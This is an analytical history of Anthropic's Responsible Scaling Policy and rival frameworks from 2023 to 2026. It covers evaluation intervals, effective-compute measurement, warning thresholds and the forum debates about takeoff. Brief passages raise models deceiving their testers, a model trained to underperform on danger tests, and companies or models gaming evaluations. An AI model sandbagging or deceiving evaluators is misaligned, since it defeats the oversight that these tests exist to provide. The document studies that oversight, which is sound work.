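The protocol therefore rests on the fairly narrow assumption that, for every dangerous ability Anthropic tests, going from the warning sign to the threshold takes more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, plus whatever growth occurs during the evaluation. The buffer is as large as Anthropic intended only if going from one to the other takes a sixfold increase.

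This assumption is much weaker than a forecast of continuous takeoff. Progress before the warning sign can be arbitrarily abrupt, as long as the jump doesn't also carry the model past the threshold. The assumption can hold whether the economy changes overnight or hardly at all. It can also hold if takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, though the company might then have to pause for a long time.

The policy also depends on each dangerous ability, such as help with biological weapons, rising slowly enough between two particular evaluations. Most of the forecasts did not predict this.

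GPT-3's arithmetic shows how little margin a fourfold testing interval could leave. Its accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent as the model grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Suppose addition were dangerous, with a hypothetical warning sign at 20 percent accuracy and a threshold at 60. If accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, the buffer between them would be about a 4.2-fold increase in computation. Testing at every fourfold increase would just catch the warning sign before the threshold, with almost no time to run the test.

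Anthropic acknowledged this dependence after using the policy for some months. It wrote in its 2024 reflections that the scaling laws behind dangerous capabilities would "ideally" be smooth, so that it could predict when those capabilities would appear. It also reported there that each new generation of models had emergent abilities, which made the next generation unusually hard to anticipate. Joseph said the policy could fail if capabilities jumped suddenly. He hoped that weaker models would try to deceive their testers and get caught, but said this was not certain.

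### Measuring effective compute

Anthropic and Davidson both used the term "effective compute" and defined it similarly. Anthropic defined it as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. Anthropic didn't name a base year, whereas Davidson measured from 2020.

Davidson used the idea to forecast, so he had to estimate future software and hardware and multiply them. Anthropic used it to measure existing models, so it could work backwards from their performance, such as their loss on a test set. Anthropic's approach partly avoids an objection that a reviewer had raised against Davidson. If a new method helps a large model more than a small one, the large model's loss reflects the extra benefit, but a fixed multiplier would miss it.

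Loss is an imprecise measure for spacing tests. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 6.7 percent, and a sixfold increase lowers it by 8.6 percent. To convert a new model's loss into effective compute, a developer has to extend the loss curve for its older methods and estimate how much compute they would have needed to reach the same loss. If the extended curve is wrong by 2 percent, the estimate is wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which is the entire worst-case margin. Loss on ordinary text also doesn't measure gains from better prompting or tools.

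*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) is an earlier and closer precedent for Anthropic's definition than Davidson's report. It estimated that the "effective training compute" available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Computation had grown 300,000-fold, and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown also suggested using scaling laws to estimate how far developers would have had to scale up older language models to match newer ones. Anthropic proposed essentially the same method for measuring effective compute three years later.

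Both men worked at OpenAI at the time and later joined Anthropic, Brown as a co-founder. Anthropic did not cite their paper in the policy, so the connection is an inference, but it is better supported than any borrowing from Davidson, because people at Anthropic already had the term and the method before Davidson published.

### Where the protocol came from

Anthropic credited ARC Evals more fully than anyone else. At the launch, it recognised ARC Evals as the originator of the framework that had "inspired our approach". In the policy itself, Anthropic wrote that it had developed its tests for autonomous replication in consultation with ARC Evals and Christiano. The documented link from Christiano to Anthropic's policy therefore covers both the general idea and one of the two kinds of test.

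Amodei said that he had devised and proposed Anthropic's safety levels himself, and had written several drafts of the policy from scratch. He spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it for three months, and another co-founder spent half of theirs. Neither Amodei's account nor the credits to Christiano mention a belief about takeoff, though either man could have brought one to the policy. Amodei presented testing at regular intervals as a way to avoid creating dangerous abilities "without even knowing we have done so".

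Anthropic took the policy's tiers from biosafety, compared its testing to the checks that car and aircraft makers perform before selling a product, and said it had drawn on policy proposals from Britain, the European Union and the United States. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government in October 2023, explains that the company published the policy partly because it wanted every leading developer to adopt one.

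The policy does not include a forecast of takeoff, either in the main text or in the appendices, which contain the version history, the tests for autonomy and misuse, and the security commitments. Anthropic came closest when it said that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and that there was a real risk the next generation of models would qualify as ASL-3. It also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, including the chance that the model would reach the next safety level. These forecasts would inform senior staff and the board but would not bind the company. Anderson-Samways and colleagues approved of combining them with tests, because a company needs forecasts to act in time but cannot yet make them reliably. The forecasts would cover only one model at a time, whereas Christiano and Davidson tried to describe the whole path to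 superhuman AI.

In the policy's section on the testing schedule, Anthropic linked to two papers about how models change with scale. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss improves smoothly, which helps explain why Anthropic measured progress in effective compute. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found that particular abilities can appear abruptly, which helps explain why Anthropic wanted to test so often.

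Anthropic did not explain in the policy why it chose fourfold and sixfold, beyond wanting the buffer to be larger than the testing interval.

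## The dispute over warning signs (October to December 2023)

In the autumn of 2023, AI safety researchers criticized Anthropic's policy and ARC Evals' general idea, and several people who had worked on them replied by explaining their thinking. Most of the argument took place on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The exchange is useful evidence of what the designers assumed, though people defending a finished policy may give reasons they thought of only afterwards.

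### Christiano's tenfold estimate

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He relied on stronger signs of dangerous capabilities appearing first, which he thought was probable. He put the probability that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%".

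Reducing the risk tenfold requires very reliable warnings. If a warning comes in time in 95 percent of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and developers respond successfully to 95 percent of those warnings, they prevent about 90 percent of catastrophes, which is a tenfold reduction. If warnings come in time in only 80 percent of cases, even a perfect response can't reduce the risk more than fivefold.

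Christiano's 90 percent figure concerned a warning before a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic's safety buffer is meant to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. His figure could be right even if Anthropic's tests often gave less margin than intended, as long as a later test caught the model before anyone used it to do serious harm.

In 2018 Christiano had expected the warning to come from weaker AI transforming the economy, but in 2023 he expected it to come from tests. His reasoning was otherwise similar. Both times he expected signs of danger to come first and give people time to respond, and he worried mainly that they would waste it. He seems to have been applying an old belief to a new kind of evidence, though in 2023 he did not mention takeoff or his earlier essay.

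Christiano also suggested that governments might limit how fast the effective compute of the leading models grows, to provide "a smoother ramp for society to adapt to AI" and reduce the risk of surprises. In 2018 he had predicted smooth progress, but here he treated it partly as something governments could help bring about. He gave no figure. At Amodei's eightfold annual growth in computation, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If governments limited growth to a doubling each year, the same increase would take two years and seven months. Such a limit would help people prepare, but it could not stop an ability from appearing abruptly at a certain level of effective compute. The proposal suggests that Christiano did not think progress would be smooth enough without intervention.

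### The challenge to the estimate

One commenter on Christiano's post thought the tenfold figure was far too high. The commenter estimated that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60 percent to about 50, a 1.2-fold reduction, because so much depends on how hard alignment is (making AI systems do what people intend). If alignment is extremely hard, the commenter argued, a pause of a few years won't be enough, even if every test works perfectly.

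Christiano replied that in such a case a very good RSP would require a much longer pause, and that he was imagining international regulation instead of voluntary promises. He said the tenfold figure reflected the probability of getting convincing evidence of danger before a catastrophe. Regulators would need standards that caught more than 90 percent of unsafe systems, but they would not need to identify every safe one. He worried much more that people would detect the danger and fail to manage it than that a failure would come before anyone detected it.

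Another reader pointed out that regulation of nuclear power, medicines and workplaces might have reduced harm tenfold or more. The first commenter accepted the point but only raised their estimate of the reduction from strong regulation from about 1.15-fold to 1.25-fold. In a separate discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with most of Christiano's post but guessed that a fivefold reduction was more achievable.

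The two sides disagreed about how much people could accomplish after a warning. They were not arguing about sudden jumps, since the person who challenged the figure was willing to assume that the tests would work. But Christiano had based his estimate on the chance of getting warnings, so his answer also shows how much the estimate depended on their being reliable.

### Dangers without a test

Another commenter asked about "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought of and so nobody tests for. This commenter wanted developers to be required to show that further scaling was safe, and compared fixing only the known problems to training a model on its test questions, which raises its score but makes people too confident about everything the test doesn't cover.

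Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern. But he did not think critics could "move the burden of proof by fiat", since they would still have to persuade governments and companies to act. He thought a written policy helped by replacing vague assurances with specific claims that people could dispute. He also saw a small but significant risk before ASL-3 and would have preferred a lower threshold. The commenter feared that specific claims would lead to overconfidence, and that regulators would then respond only to dangers backed by concrete new evidence.

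An unknown danger can develop gradually, as the reoffending predictions that Ganguli and colleagues studied had shown. Gradual growth gives people more time to notice a dangerous ability by accident, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks for it.

One partial answer is to test for something that should come before most dangers, whatever they are. In a comment that appears to be his, Christiano had recommended autonomous replication for this purpose because it seemed "likely to be easier than almost anything catastrophic", including an intelligence explosion or a coup. Barnes had made the same argument. However, he added that by the time a model could replicate, there would already be a meaningful probability of catastrophe unless developers had much more comprehensive tests.

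Someone who had helped draft Anthropic's method for drawing out a model's abilities listed the criticisms they would most like to see, including an argument that fourfold intervals were too large and that developers "could blow past the intended capability limits". They saw perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that better tools and fine-tuning could overcome the key limitations of existing models, and said they would not be scaling up at all if the decision were theirs. At least one contributor therefore regarded the interval as provisional and took the possibility of a sudden jump seriously.

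### "Marginally continuous"

Evan Hubinger made the clearest statement about takeoff in *RSPs are pauses done right*, published on October 14, 2023. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and had previously worked at MIRI, argued that anyone who wanted a pause should specify what would end it and write that condition into an RSP.

A supporter of the proposed six-month pause objected that RSPs relied on there being a substantial period in which models could trigger the tests but could not yet cause an existential catastrophe. Hubinger agreed that this was tricky. In principle, a developer can set a test at any level of ability, so some level must be both detectable and safe, but it is hard to identify in advance. He expected dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, which would provide many early warnings of the same danger but would also mean that "they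 could all come at you at once".

He recommended testing throughout training and limiting how far a company could scale beyond the last model it had shown to be safe. He concluded that "takeoff only has to be marginally continuous for this to work". An extremely abrupt takeoff might defeat the policy, but he thought one was unlikely.

Hubinger was only one of the people involved in drafting the policy, and he wrote this about a month after Anthropic adopted it. He was stating what the policy needed to work, not explaining how Anthropic had chosen its design. Still, his remark shows that a drafter understood that the policy depended on some continuity and believed there would be enough. Anthropic had similarly said earlier that it tended to expect "a bit of continuity". Another participant, who thought the policy was a reasonable outline, listed its elements as including "assume continuity",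 running tests and leaving a safety buffer.

Hubinger had also claimed that developers could test capabilities reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering. David Krueger, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed. He pointed out that new ways of getting more out of a model arrive frequently and unpredictably, and that a model connected to tools and other software may be able to do much more than it could alone. Later users may therefore find capabilities that the developer's tests missed.

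Hubinger conceded that his claim had probably been too strong, but he thought such improvements had usually been small compared with the gains from scaling. He suggested testing for abilities that would make the improvements larger, such as a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. If a model showed such an ability, the company could restrict the model to uses where the surrounding software had been tested too. This would reduce the risk from deployment, but it would not protect against someone who stole the weights and built better software around them.

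### Habryka and Greenblatt

In *What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, Greenblatt defended RSPs in a written dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Greenblatt thought that if developers scaled up by a quarter of a GPT generation at a time, researchers could design a test that would signal danger while the chance of an existential catastrophe was still below 1 percent. He was less sure they could do this for 0.1 percent. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, so a quarter of a generation is an increase of about 4.2 times (the fourth root of 300), almost the same as Anthropic's steps.

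Habryka, the critic, granted much of this. He thought people could probably identify roughly how much computation would make AI dangerous, provided there were no huge algorithmic breakthroughs and AI did not start improving itself. Those exceptions matter because people who predict a sudden takeoff expect those events. But Habryka focused mostly on a different objection.

An RSP needs one test to signal danger and another to decide when development may continue. Habryka doubted that any safety test could stay reliable when companies had billions or trillions of dollars at stake in passing it. Greenblatt agreed that tests for continuing development were very tricky. He also said that his proposed danger test might not work if a developer trained a model to do badly on it while remaining capable. Gradual progress doesn't help with either problem, since companies have the same incentive to game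 a test however fast AI advances.

Habryka also objected that Anthropic had postponed its most important decisions by leaving ASL-4 undefined. He worried that the policy would win the company support from safety researchers, and that too few of them would be independent enough to object by the time the definition was due. Like Christiano, he expected warning signs and worried about the response. He thought there would be plenty of evidence within a few years that AI systems were not aligned, and his main question was what companies would do about it.

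Greenblatt later became more cynical. Looking back on the dialogue, he wrote that companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally, so voluntary RSPs would have to help by building consensus or encouraging work on protections. He also thought it unlikely that companies would commit in advance to tests that nobody could game.

### Warnings that had already come

Some critics thought the warning signs were already there. Greg Colbourn, commenting on Hubinger's post, wrote that the fire alarm had been ringing for months. Another critic, who worked on AI standards, pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users after months of testing, and to companies' failure to stop people from bypassing their models' safeguards. This critic also quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rocket seals on earlier flights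 and were reassured when no disaster followed. Feynman considered the erosion a warning that the equipment was not working as designed.

The comparison suggests that a series of small, harmless failures can raise people's confidence when it should lower it, much as Kokotajlo had feared in 2020. Capability thresholds are supposed to prevent this by defining in advance what counts as a warning, but they can do so only for dangers the developer has identified.

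The same critic wanted AI companies to set a maximum acceptable risk and show that they were below it, as is standard practice in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor design to have a core-damage risk below one in 10,000 a year. Anthropic instead called some risks "unlikely" without giving a number. Some forecasters and safety researchers the critic asked put the chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction above 1 percent a year, and as high as 5 percent. These were informal estimates from acquaintances, so they are better evidence of disagreement than of the size of the risk.

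The critic also doubted that companies would have time to improve weak first versions, because aviation safety had taken decades and many crashes to improve. A defender of RSPs, probably Hubinger, answered that this objection seemed to depend on AI arriving very soon or taking off very fast. He expected AI's growing economic impact to create repeated opportunities to pass better rules. This argument resembles Christiano's from 2018 and faces the same objection from Kokotajlo, that AI might become dangerous before it had much economic effect.

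### Karnofsky's compromise

In his October 27 post, Karnofsky supported RSPs without claiming that warnings would come in time. He found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or better techniques for using existing models, would produce a model capable of catastrophe. He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 percent, and thought it unrealistic to expect adequate protections to be ready if it came that soon.

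If everyone had shared his views, he would have paused AI development worldwide. Development might then have continued in small steps with further pauses between them, perhaps for decades. That plan would still rely on testing, but it would remove most of the pressure to hurry, because nobody would take the next step until the protections for it were ready.

Karnofsky supported RSPs because he thought others could support them too, including those who considered the risks far-fetched, manageable or less important than staying ahead of other countries. He thought that once people agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about making them stricter. His reasons were mostly political and did not depend on a forecast of continuous takeoff.

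Karnofsky also worried that a badly designed pause could make later progress more abrupt. If governments banned large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers might advance extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Christiano had a similar concern about a pause that covered only Western countries. A commenter on Christiano's post replied that AI Impacts had found no historical example of a build-up of unused hardware leading to a jump in progress. Karnofsky's concern also applies to RSPs, because a company that pauses because of a test result may resume with better chips and algorithms.

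### Which objections require a jump

The table separates the objections that depend on sudden progress from those that would remain if every dangerous ability grew gradually.

| Objection | Does it require a jump? |
|---|---|
| A dangerous ability could appear between two tests | Yes |
| A model could skip an AI Safety Level | Yes |
| A new technique could make a tested model dangerous | Partly, because a safety buffer can absorb small improvements |
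| Nobody would have time to improve the rules | No, but it requires fast progress |
| Nobody tests for unknown dangers | No |
| Companies or models could game the tests | No |
| The policies do not set a maximum acceptable risk | No |
| Companies could weaken or ignore voluntary promises | No |
| Developers should have to prove that scaling is safe | No, but a jump would strengthen the case |

Most of the criticism falls in the lower part of the table. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the policies that companies had submitted for a British government summit. He thought none were close to adequate, although some were importantly better than others, and that independent risk assessments were a glaring omission from what the government had asked for. MIRI was the organization best known for expecting a sudden takeoff, but the concern about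 independent assessment also applies to a gradual one, because a company could still be too lenient in assessing its own risks.

The defenders largely accepted the objection about voluntary promises. ARC Evals originally described RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes, in the text reproduced in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*. In the edited version, METR instead compares the benefits of RSPs with "business as usual" and calls them a first step that concerned companies could take on their own.

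The dispute over the burden of proof is harder to classify. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter calling for a pause, wanted developers to convince an outside body that scaling was safe before they continued. A company that could end its own pause would face the same competitive pressure that had made it scale. Amodei had said in an interview that a responsible scaling plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". This is safe only if the company can identify the dangerous points before it reaches them.

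A good test result on one model is some evidence about the next, slightly larger one if abilities grow gradually, but much weaker evidence if they can jump. The possibility of jumps therefore strengthens the case for making developers prove safety first. One defender of Anthropic's tests, commenting on Karnofsky's post, thought they did put the burden on the company and kept the overall risk below 1 percent for the time being. The defender thought most of the remaining risk came from abilities rising too fast for tests at fourfold intervals, rather than from the tests' other weaknesses.

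### Support from people who expect a jump

Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *The current state of RSPs* (2024) that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them. This applies to people who expect danger in 2026 or in 2040, but not to people who expect no warning at all, since they have no reason to think the response will ever begin.

Such a person could still benefit from protections that a company adopts before any test triggers. If Anthropic secured its weights early, a model that unexpectedly jumped past a threshold would be harder to steal. An RSP that made companies and governments take the idea of a pause seriously might also make a stricter policy easier to obtain. But an RSP could also reassure policymakers enough to prevent stronger regulation.

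Suppose, for example, that without RSPs there is a 20 percent chance of strict regulation, which would prevent 80 percent of catastrophes, whether gradual or sudden. Suppose also that, without strict regulation, RSPs would prevent half of the gradual catastrophes and none of the sudden ones. Someone who expects 70 percent of catastrophes to be sudden should then support RSPs unless they would reduce the chance of strict regulation from 20 percent to below about 2 percent. For someone who expects 90 percent to be sudden, that threshold is about 15 percent.

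Someone who thinks a jump is likely but not certain therefore has good reason to support an RSP as a minimum, unless it would make stronger rules much less likely. Someone almost certain of a jump has much less reason to, and should care more about measures that take effect without a warning. Christiano said he would support one such measure, stricter protections for work on any system bigger than LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released earlier that year.

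## How the evaluation rules fared as capabilities grew (2024–2026)

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and still listed the ninth, version 3.4, as current in December 2026. By then Anthropic had dropped the fourfold testing interval, the sixfold safety buffer and the general promise to pause. The table gives each rule's history, using the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

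| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0–2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0–3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute interval | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Fourfold | None |
| Time interval | Three months | Six months of improvements made after training | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | Informal estimates | None |
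| Pause | When protections for the next level are not ready | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Required only in situations that depend on competitors |

Anthropic dropped the buffer because it could not measure it, and the general promise to pause because competitors had not made the same promise.

### The first year of testing

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0 and reported a few failures. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, which it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

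That last failure matters most for a capability gate. Anthropic explained that it had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal for the time being, when "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but thought it might need quantitative predictions later. This is the company's clearest statement that its safety margin relied on gradual progress. But because Anthropic was explaining a shortfall, the statement is better evidence of what it believed in 2024 than of why it had chosen a sixfold buffer a year earlier.

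Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024. Anthropic kept the interval of one test per fourfold increase but doubled the time interval to six months, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Both reasons are credible, but readers of version 1.0 could at least check that the buffer was larger than the fourfold interval. Without a stated buffer, nobody outside the company could tell whether that interval was short enough.

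Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Instead, it would have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, which was closer to what critics had asked of developers in 2023, to prove that scaling was safe. Autonomous replication became a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically trigger stronger protections. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, since such a system might cause rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced the company's ability to evaluate them. This threshold concerns takeoff, about which Version 1.0 had made no forecast.

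### Intervals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other leading developers adopted compute-based intervals for a while. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or somebody made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind, in its first Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Over the 10,000-fold gap that Davidson thought most likely, OpenAI's interval would give about thirteen tests, Anthropic's six or seven, and Google DeepMind's five.

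Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI kept its numerical testing interval. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision calls for regular tests, and for more frequent ones if fast progress makes the safety buffer inadequate. OpenAI's April 2025 revision ties testing mainly to new and updated deployments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company frameworks as covering how and when developers will assess their models, but a framework can fit that description without setting any interval.

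### Applying ASL-3 for the first time

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and, as a precaution, applied ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time. It said it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. But the model had improved enough that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

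The precursor condition held in this case, because Anthropic noticed signs of the danger in weaker models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, was still below the threshold, but Anthropic had warned that there was a substantial chance its next model would need ASL-3. The company never got a clear signal that a model had crossed the threshold, and under a rule that required proof of danger, it could have carried on without the new protections. But it now had to show that a model was safely below the threshold, so the uncertainty was a reason to add them.

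The protections were ready too, mainly because Anthropic had started work before the warning. It had published its plans for ASL-3 the previous October and was already building some of the safeguards. The two releases were only three months apart, much less than the year or two that better security might take.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release, excluded sophisticated insiders and state-influenced insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access, more likely by bypassing the safeguards than by theft. That may well be right, but when a company narrows a requirement a week before having to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its readiness came from better protections.

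### Task horizons

METR keeps the best public record of how capabilities grew over this period. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

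A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and tenfold in a year. Anthropic's original autonomy test used tasks that take a specialist two to eight hours. The horizon would take 7.2 months to go from two hours to eight, so a developer testing every six months would run at least one test in that period, and one testing every three months would run at least two. If autonomy had been the only danger, either schedule would have been enough to detect it before the horizon passed eight hours.

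Models would probably have started to pass the original test during 2025, since it allowed ten attempts at each task. Anthropic's first warning sign was therefore detectable, as planned, but the company had already decided that autonomy at this level did not require the stronger protections of ASL-3.

Progress also sped up without an obvious jump. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. It noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from how well its attempts turn out.

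These results support a continuous takeoff more than a sudden one. But a horizon averages over many tasks, so it could hide a jump in a particular skill like those Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022. The tests are also becoming harder to build. A 27-hour task takes a specialist more than three working days to complete once, so measuring human performance on it is expensive. And a test that a model passes easily gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

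### Counting progress in compute

A test interval set in effective compute requires the developer to measure effective compute, which became harder as the sources of progress changed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

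Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is a model's loss before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 against o3's 149.

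OpenAI's own figures make the problem look worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. A change in how the models divide text into tokens may distort the comparison. But if it is even roughly right, a company that estimated effective compute from pretraining loss would have found hardly any growth over that period, and would have had little reason to test under a fourfold rule.

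Anthropic's six-month rule existed partly to catch improvements of this kind. A developer can also infer effective compute from scores on difficult tasks, which do reflect reinforcement learning. But those scores depend on which tasks the developer chooses, so this method lacks the main advantage of counting compute, which a developer can do without first knowing which abilities are dangerous.

Counting only physical computation would be worse. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example of ordinary progress in which physical computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. If faster algorithms accounted for all of the increase, physical computation would still grow threefold a year, and a rule that required tests after each fourfold increase in physical computation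 would leave about 15 months between them. The same rule applied to effective compute would leave just under four months.

| | Ordinary progress | Doubled progress |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute per year | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Time between tests, counting effective compute | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time between tests, counting physical computation | 15 months | 15 months |
| Growth in effective compute between those 15-month tests | 16-fold | 256-fold |
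| Time to cross a sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Unlike an evaluation interval fixed in months, one set in effective compute shortens automatically as progress accelerates, provided someone can measure effective compute. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the ordinary rate but ninefold at the doubled rate, which is more than the old sixfold buffer. Moving to a Risk Report every three to six months has this weakness, although Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

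### Davidson's early warnings

In March 2025 Davidson applied his work on takeoff to company policies. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson 2025) proposed a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. AI would reach the threshold if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If better algorithms had been halving the computation needed to train a given model every year, they would then halve it every four months, an eightfold gain in a year without new chips. Davidson thought a threefold speedup would probably require AI that could automate more than three quarters of the work.

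Davidson's first warning sign was three years' worth of software progress in eighteen months, plausibly because of AI. He noted that this works only "as long as acceleration happens somewhat gradually". To cover a sudden acceleration, he added a test of whether a model can do AI research tasks on its own. For example, a company might argue that a model unable to do five out of ten such tasks would not speed up research much. He proposed that the company pause if either sign appeared, unless it already had strong protections, including security against states and an outside body that approves important decisions.

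The first sign can come too late even when acceleration is gradual, because it measures progress over the previous eighteen months. Suppose the pace starts at its old level and doubles smoothly every year. When the previous eighteen months contain three years' worth of progress, the current pace is already 3.2 times the old one, past the danger point of three times. The warning comes before that point only if the pace takes more than about fourteen months to double. Davidson also suggested a quicker version, for cases in which AI is very likely the cause, that requires only a year's progress in six months. In the same example, it would trigger at 2.4 times the old pace, about four months before the danger point. He wanted companies to measure every two months, so they could notice the trigger up to two months late and have as little as two months left to act.

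He also proposed speed limits, under which a company would work out how fast it could improve its models while its safety procedures still worked, and promise not to go faster unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. He argued that at very high speeds, tests might be too infrequent, unexpected dangers might go unnoticed, and whistleblowers might not have time to speak up. Unlike a capability threshold, which only indicates when a company needs to be ready, a speed limit addresses the readiness condition directly.

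### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research soon became hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

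Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects the pace of capabilities progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. The pace must be twice what it would be without AI's help and twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, so the threshold is not met if AI merely keeps progress steady while other sources of growth slow down. Davidson would have treated a doubling in software progress as a warning and a tripling as the danger, whereas Anthropic treats a doubling in overall progress as the threshold itself.

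METR, which was given extensive access to Anthropic, found in October 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can check little of the reasoning.

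Researchers also dispute how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, whereas *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) put the share below half. Tadepalli modelled progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and the extra compute accounts for 45 percent of the growth. AI's share matters for the policy because Anthropic's threshold requires automation to be a substantial cause of the acceleration.

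METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explained that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not cross the threshold, though it was uncertain.

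The precursor condition held for automated research. Weaker systems helped with research before stronger ones could take it over, and people inside and outside Anthropic saw this. It is much less clear that the testing condition held. Experts with access to private data could not agree on whether the warning had come, and METR published its view only five days before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Anthropic used a forecast to declare this before it had observed a model that clearly crossed the line, which it could not have done by testing alone. But others can check that judgment less easily than a score on a fixed set of tasks.

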